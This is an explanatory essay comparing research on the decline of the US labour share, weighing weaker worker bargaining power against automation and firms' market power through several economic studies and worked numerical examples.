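Since the early 1980s, the American labour share has fallen and profits have risen. Until the pandemic, unemployment and inflation also tended to fall, while firms used more capital relative to output. No single explanation fits all of these trends. Weaker bargaining power is consistent with all of them except the greater use of capital, which automation can explain.

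### The case for worker power

Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that the loss of worker power is the best single explanation for changes in the labour share, wages and employment. In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, a column about the paper, they attribute the loss to weaker private-sector unions, a lower real minimum wage, more demanding shareholders and "ruthless" management.

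Stansbury and Summers measure workers' loss of bargaining power through worker rents, which they estimate declined between 1982 and 2016 in American companies outside finance. If owners receive the lost rents and nothing else changes, a fall in rents equal to 1% of value added lowers the labour share by one percentage point. Stansbury and Summers conclude that much of the decline in rents was a transfer from workers to owners (quoted in Cauvel and Pacitti, 2021, *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*). If competition had eliminated the rents instead, customers would have gained through lower prices.

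*Declining worker power and American economic performance* argues against firms' market power as the explanation mainly on the evidence of unemployment. A firm that gains control over its market can raise prices by producing less, so it needs fewer workers. But the American economy became able to sustain lower unemployment without rising inflation. Weaker bargaining power can explain this, because firms earn more from each person they hire and so create more jobs. A shortage of workers also raises pay by less, so unemployment can fall further before wages start to push up prices. A summary of the paper also reports little evidence that employers had become more concentrated or that jobs had become harder to find.

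Studies that find rising markups don't settle the matter, because a firm's markup also rises when it pays its workers less and keeps its prices the same.

Stansbury and Summers also found that the labour share fell more and profits rose more in industries where worker rents fell more, according to an extract from their column republished by the bank ING (2020). Falling rents explained these differences much better than rising concentration did. They add that much of the fall in the labour share occurred in manufacturing, where foreign competition makes a large rise in monopoly power unlikely.

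But manufacturing is also where firms installed most of their robots, and the comparison with concentration doesn't show that rents matter more than automation. Automation may also have caused rents to fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American firms automated jobs with especially high rents, which would lower total rents even if workers in the remaining jobs kept all their bargaining power.

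Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, as reported by Cauvel and Pacitti, found that differences between industries in how much unions declined explained only a small part of the fall in the labour share. They put more weight on import competition. But comparing industries can miss part of the effect, because weaker unions may also lower pay at non-union firms.

The unemployment argument is also indirect. It counts strongly against market power as the only explanation, but other changes can lower unemployment too, such as an ageing workforce with fewer young people moving between jobs.

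### Sorting American data into four causes

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020) tested all four explanations together in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, using quarterly American data from 1983 to 2018 on output, hourly wages, hours worked and company profits. Their statistical model predicts each series from the previous year's values of all four series. They then attribute the movements it doesn't predict to four causes, called shocks.

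To tell the shocks apart, they simulated a theoretical model 10,000 times with different settings, including elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 1.5. They kept the predictions that held in nearly all the simulations four years after a shock:

| Four years after the shock | Weaker bargaining power | More automation | Less market power for firms | Cheaper capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Up | Up | Up | Up |
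| Wages | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Hours worked | Up | Down | Not specified | Not specified |
| Profits | Not specified | Not specified | Down | Up |

Weaker bargaining power and automation both lower wages, so hours worked have to separate them. Cheaper labour leads firms to employ more people, while automation reduces their need for workers. Bergholt and colleagues specified nothing about the labour share itself, which follows from

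change in labour share ≈ change in wages + change in hours − change in output

with all changes in per cent. Suppose that automation lowers wages by 0.5% and hours by 0.3% and raises output by 0.2%. The labour share then falls by 1%, because all three changes reduce it. Now suppose that weaker bargaining power lowers wages by 0.5% but raises hours by 0.6% and output by 0.5%. The labour share falls by only 0.4%, because the extra work offsets most of the loss.

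Automation therefore explains the most in these results, accounting for over 80% of the unpredicted variation in the labour share in the short run and at least half over ten years. Firms' market power accounts for most of the rest at longer horizons. Bargaining power accounts for some of the variation in the first few quarters and almost none later. When bargaining power falls, the labour share drops at once, but the central estimate of the effect then returns towards zero.

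These percentages describe variation in the labour share, not the size of its fall. To explain the fall, Bergholt and colleagues traced the shocks through time. They found that automation became increasingly important from the early 2000s, and market power after 2009. They also see the early decline of unions as evidence against weaker bargaining power as an explanation for the fall.

Bargaining power matters much more for wages and employment than for the labour share. It is the main cause of variation in hours worked and one of three important causes of variation in wages and output. Weaker bargaining power could therefore have affected pay and jobs a great deal while barely changing the labour share. But the bargaining shock includes anything that changes the pay at which people are willing to work, such as an ageing population or a stronger taste for leisure, so these results don't reflect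 only unions or labour law.

Automation and market power remained the main causes when Bergholt and colleagues used other measures of the labour share. One measure excluded research, software and similar products from investment, as the national accounts did before 1999. This reduced the fall in the labour share since 1948 from about 0.07 percentage points a year to 0.03, but automation was still the largest cause. When they required capital and labour to be easy substitutes, market power explained about half of the variation in the labour share over ten years.

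The results depend more on how the four shocks are defined. Every unpredicted movement has to count as one of them, so anything else that raises output while lowering wages and hours counts as automation. Bergholt and colleagues acknowledge that moving production abroad could have these effects.

By contrast, Cauvel and Pacitti report that Mendieta-Muñoz and co-authors, who studied almost the same period, attribute the fall in the labour share between 1985 and 2018 mainly to negative wage shocks, which they link to changes in American labour-market institutions.

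### If bargaining power itself changes automation

The four shocks are supposed to be independent, but a loss of bargaining power can change how much firms automate, and automation can change workers' bargaining power. The method would classify these combined changes by what happens to output, wages and hours:

| What happens | Likely pattern | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper labour leads firms to buy fewer machines | Output up, wages down, hours up | Bargaining power |
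| A weaker union can no longer block a machine | Output up, wages down, hours down | Automation |
| Workers accept less because a machine could replace them | Output up, wages down, hours up | Bargaining power |
| Owners take workers' rents and output falls slightly | Output down, wages down, profits up | Firms' market power |

The first case could help explain why bargaining power seems to have no lasting effect on the labour share. Workers lose income at once, but over the next few years firms may give them tasks that machines would otherwise have done. The estimated effect of bargaining power includes this recovery, so it could be near zero even if the wage cut harmed workers.

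If weaker unions mainly gave firms more freedom to automate, the method would understate the importance of bargaining power. Suppose automation explains half of the variation in the labour share, and a fifth of this automation happened because unions became weaker. Bargaining power would then explain another 10% of the variation. The true fraction is unknown, but evidence that German works councils didn't hinder robot adoption suggests it is small in Germany.

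The last row matters most for the dispute with Stansbury and Summers. If owners take rents from workers without changing how many people they employ, output hardly moves. This would look like a loss of bargaining power if output rose slightly, or a gain in market power if it fell slightly. So some of what Bergholt and colleagues attribute to market power after 2009 could be weaker bargaining power.

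The study also has difficulty capturing slow effects, because it follows each shock for only ten years and wages can influence invention for decades. If a pay cut in the 1980s changed which machines were available in the 2000s, the method would probably treat their arrival as a new automation shock.

### Combining institutions and automation

Jacobo includes both weaker bargaining power and automation in one model. In this model, more generous unemployment benefits or other support for workers raise wages, the labour share and the ratio of capital to output, but lower employment and profitability. Weaker support has the opposite effects, so it can explain higher profits and lower unemployment but not the greater use of capital. More automation lowers wages, employment and the labour share, and raises the ratio of capital to output.

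Jacobo set the levels of bargaining power and automation in his model to match the return on capital and capital's share of costs in the United States around 1950, 1963, 1980, 1998 and 2010. He then let only one change at a time. When only bargaining power changed, the model reproduced the rise in profits and the fall in unemployment from the 1980s, but it wrongly predicted less investment relative to output. When only automation changed, the model matched investment and much of the fall in the labour share after 2000, but not the earlier changes in profits and unemployment.

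Jacobo also uses the model to argue that rising labour costs encouraged automation after 1964, and that weaker support for workers may explain why automation grew slowly between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. Automation sped up again after 2000 while the labour share was falling, so he thinks better technology or tax cuts on equipment were more likely causes than expensive labour.

But his estimates also suggest that technology, rather than pay, was the main limit on automation around 1980. At the wages of the time, it would have been profitable to automate about twice as many tasks as machines could do, so a modest pay cut would have changed little. This weakens the argument that lower labour costs explain the slow growth of the next two decades.

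Jacobo's model counts the return that investors require as part of the surplus that bargaining divides between owners and workers. Economists normally count it as a cost. Suppose that a firm sells 100 dollars of output, pays 60 in wages and loses 15 through wear on its machines, which leaves 25. If investors require 5% on 300 dollars of capital, economists would normally subtract another 15 dollars and count only the remaining 10 as pure profit. Jacobo counts the whole 25 as surplus. He follows the economist Piero Sraffa, who argued that technology alone can't determine the return on capital.

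Jacobo's model includes only two causes, automation and weaker worker bargaining power, so any rise in profits that automation can't explain has to come from weaker bargaining power. In a conventional model, it could also come from riskier investment or less competition between firms. Jacobo leaves out firms' market power, partly because he thinks it is hard to distinguish from a loss of worker power. His results therefore show that weaker bargaining power could explain the rise in profits, but not that it does so better than market power.

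The measure of automation also depends on treating depreciation as the only cost of capital. Under this assumption, capital's share of costs rises when firms replace long-lasting buildings with software that soon becomes outdated. The model would count some of this rise as automation even if no machine took over a worker's task. But the automation estimates rise at similar times to two independent patent-based measures, so depreciation is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

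Other choices also affect Jacobo's results. He leaves out finance, property, education, health and professional services because he doubts how official statistics value their output. He reports that the labour share kept rising after the 1980s only in sectors with these measurement problems, so leaving them out makes the decline in the labour share steeper. He also has to assume a hiring cost of about 4.5 times a worker's average output, far more than in other studies, to obtain profits high enough for the economy to keep growing.

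In the model, workers have less bargaining power (β) when they are less able to wait for an agreement. β is highest around 1980, but even then it can't exceed about 0.12 without leaving too little profit for growth. With the model's monthly job loss rate of 3.4%, a β of 0.12 implies that workers value a dollar next month at only about 80 cents today, and few people are that impatient. β is therefore better read as a summary of everything that weakens workers than as a measure of how long they can wait.

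A later version, *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023), gives institutions a larger role. It concludes that the rise and fall of worker power is probably the main structural change behind changes in the labour share, profits and unemployment since the Second World War. Automation remains important for the labour share and the use of capital. Bargaining power depends partly on how easily firms can find other workers, which Jacobo infers from unemployment data. But he still treats profits as a surplus, so the larger role for institutions does not independently confirm the earlier result.

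### What it costs to lose a job

Cauvel and Pacitti measure bargaining power by how much income a worker would lose in the year after losing a job:

cost of job loss = w − [Uwᵤ + (1 − U)wᵣ]

where w is the old wage, U is the fraction of the year spent unemployed, wᵤ is income while unemployed and wᵣ is pay in the next job. A worker who earns 1,000 dollars a week, spends a fifth of the year on benefits of 300 dollars and then finds a job at 900 loses an average of 220 dollars a week.

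In American data from 1960 to 2016, Cauvel and Pacitti found that a 1% higher cost of job loss was associated with a labour share about 0.11% lower in the long run, or 0.07% lower when they controlled for government budgets and interest rates. If the loss in the example grew by a tenth, to 242 dollars, a labour share of 60% would fall to about 59.4% on the higher estimate. For the share to fall from 60% to 54%, the cost of job loss would have to become about 2.7 times as large on the higher estimate, or 4.2 times as large on the lower one.

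The measure reflects outside options more than β. In the first example, the fall in β cut the worker's rent from 10 dollars an hour to 5. Losing the job then cost the worker less, so by this measure the worker became stronger, but Stansbury and Summers would count the smaller rent as a loss of power.

Both measures could still have worsened for American workers. Their pay may have moved closer to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and those who lost a job may have taken longer to find another. But the two studies would then be measuring different changes, so one wouldn't confirm the other.

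Cauvel and Pacitti also tested major strikes as a measure of bargaining power. A 1% fall in strikes lowered the labour share by 0.03%, and the effect was not significant without the policy controls. They call this effect fairly weak, but major strikes became far rarer over the period, and a 90% fall would imply a labour share about 6% lower, for example 56% instead of 60%.

They argue that automation, trade, finance and firms' market power all lower the labour share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. Higher values of their index of these changes were associated with a higher cost of job loss, but the long-run association disappeared when they measured that cost as a percentage of the old wage. This approach can't separate the effect of weaker bargaining power from that of automation, because it treats automation as one of the causes of weaker bargaining power.

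### Comparisons between countries

Studies of labour-law reforms avoid some of these problems because they follow a known change in workers' protection. Ciminelli, Duval and Furceri found that major reforms of job protection in advanced economies may have caused large movements in the labour share, according to Bergholt and colleagues. But job protection is only one part of bargaining power, and a reform that makes dismissal easier also makes it easier to replace staff with machines. The total effect on the labour share could therefore include both weaker bargaining power and easier automation.

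An older study of 12 OECD countries by Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul found a weak link in the other direction, between more labour disputes and a lower labour share. But disputes may be a poor measure of bargaining power, since a union strong enough to win without striking would appear weak.

Petreski and Tanevski (2023), in *'Bargain your share'*, compared up to 23 manufacturing industries in 69 countries, mostly around 2020. Where collective bargaining coverage was 10% higher, the labour share was about 0.8% higher. The difference was 1.4% when they used past union membership and the number of years since a country ratified an international bargaining convention to isolate the effect of coverage.

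If the link in these estimates held over time and across whole economies, the fall in average OECD coverage from 47% to 33.6% would lower a labour share of 60% by about 2 to 3 percentage points. That is a sizeable part of the worldwide decline of 6 points that Karabarbounis reports. The calculation is only illustrative, because countries with high coverage differ in many other ways, and comparing countries at one point in time can't show what happens when coverage falls.

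The link was different in the 28 countries that had moved from central planning to markets. Stronger bargaining went with a lower labour share there in three of six comparisons, while the difference from other countries was not significant in the other three. A 10% higher coverage rate in these countries went with a labour share about 1% to 4% lower. Petreski and Tanevski suggest that foreign companies brought automation and larger firms with them, which offset or delayed the gains from bargaining. This would resemble the French experience, but they had no data on machines to test the explanation.

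Their sample of these countries was also small, and the end of central planning changed much more than bargaining. Labour shares rose in most of these economies even as unions shrank. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, the labour share rose from 27.5% in 1990 to 55.6% in 2020. This pattern is a reason not to apply the results to the United States or Western Europe.

### When a lower labour share comes with higher wages

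The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls if output per worker grows enough. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation usually lowers the share and raises the average wage in this way. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest average wage depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage.

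They estimate that the labour share is too high in this sense in the United States and 11 other rich countries. In the United States, a 1% lower share would raise the average wage by 2.4%, and the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. If workers produce 50 dollars an hour and receive 30, a fall in their share from 60% to 57% would raise the wage to about 33.60 dollars. Output would then have to rise to about 59 dollars an hour without extra capital or other technical progress, which seems a lot for such a small change in the share.

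The large effect comes partly from the unit in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. When σ is one, their formula implies that a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by

λ ln k − 1 per cent

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. With a labour share of 60% and capital of 220 dollars an hour, the wage rises by about 2.2%. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.22 and the wage falls by about 1.9%. Using dollars amounts to assuming that technologies with different labour shares are equally productive when each hour of work has one dollar of capital. Using thousands moves that point to 1,000 dollars. The proof that a lower share can raise wages still holds, but the evidence that it would do so in all 12 countries is much weaker than it looks.

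The argument doesn't apply to a direct loss of bargaining power. Autor and Kausik point out that if owners lower the labour share by taking rents or using market power, wages fall without a matching gain in productivity. In the example, if output stayed at 50 dollars, a fall in the share to 57% would cut the wage to 28.50 dollars. Pay could therefore rise or fall with the same three-point drop in the labour share, depending on what caused the drop.

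Their argument also raises a problem for Bergholt and colleagues, who count a change as automation only if wages are lower four years later. If some automation raised productivity enough to increase wages within that time, their method would attribute the effects of that automation to something else. They could then have understated the amount of automation and made it look worse for workers than it was.
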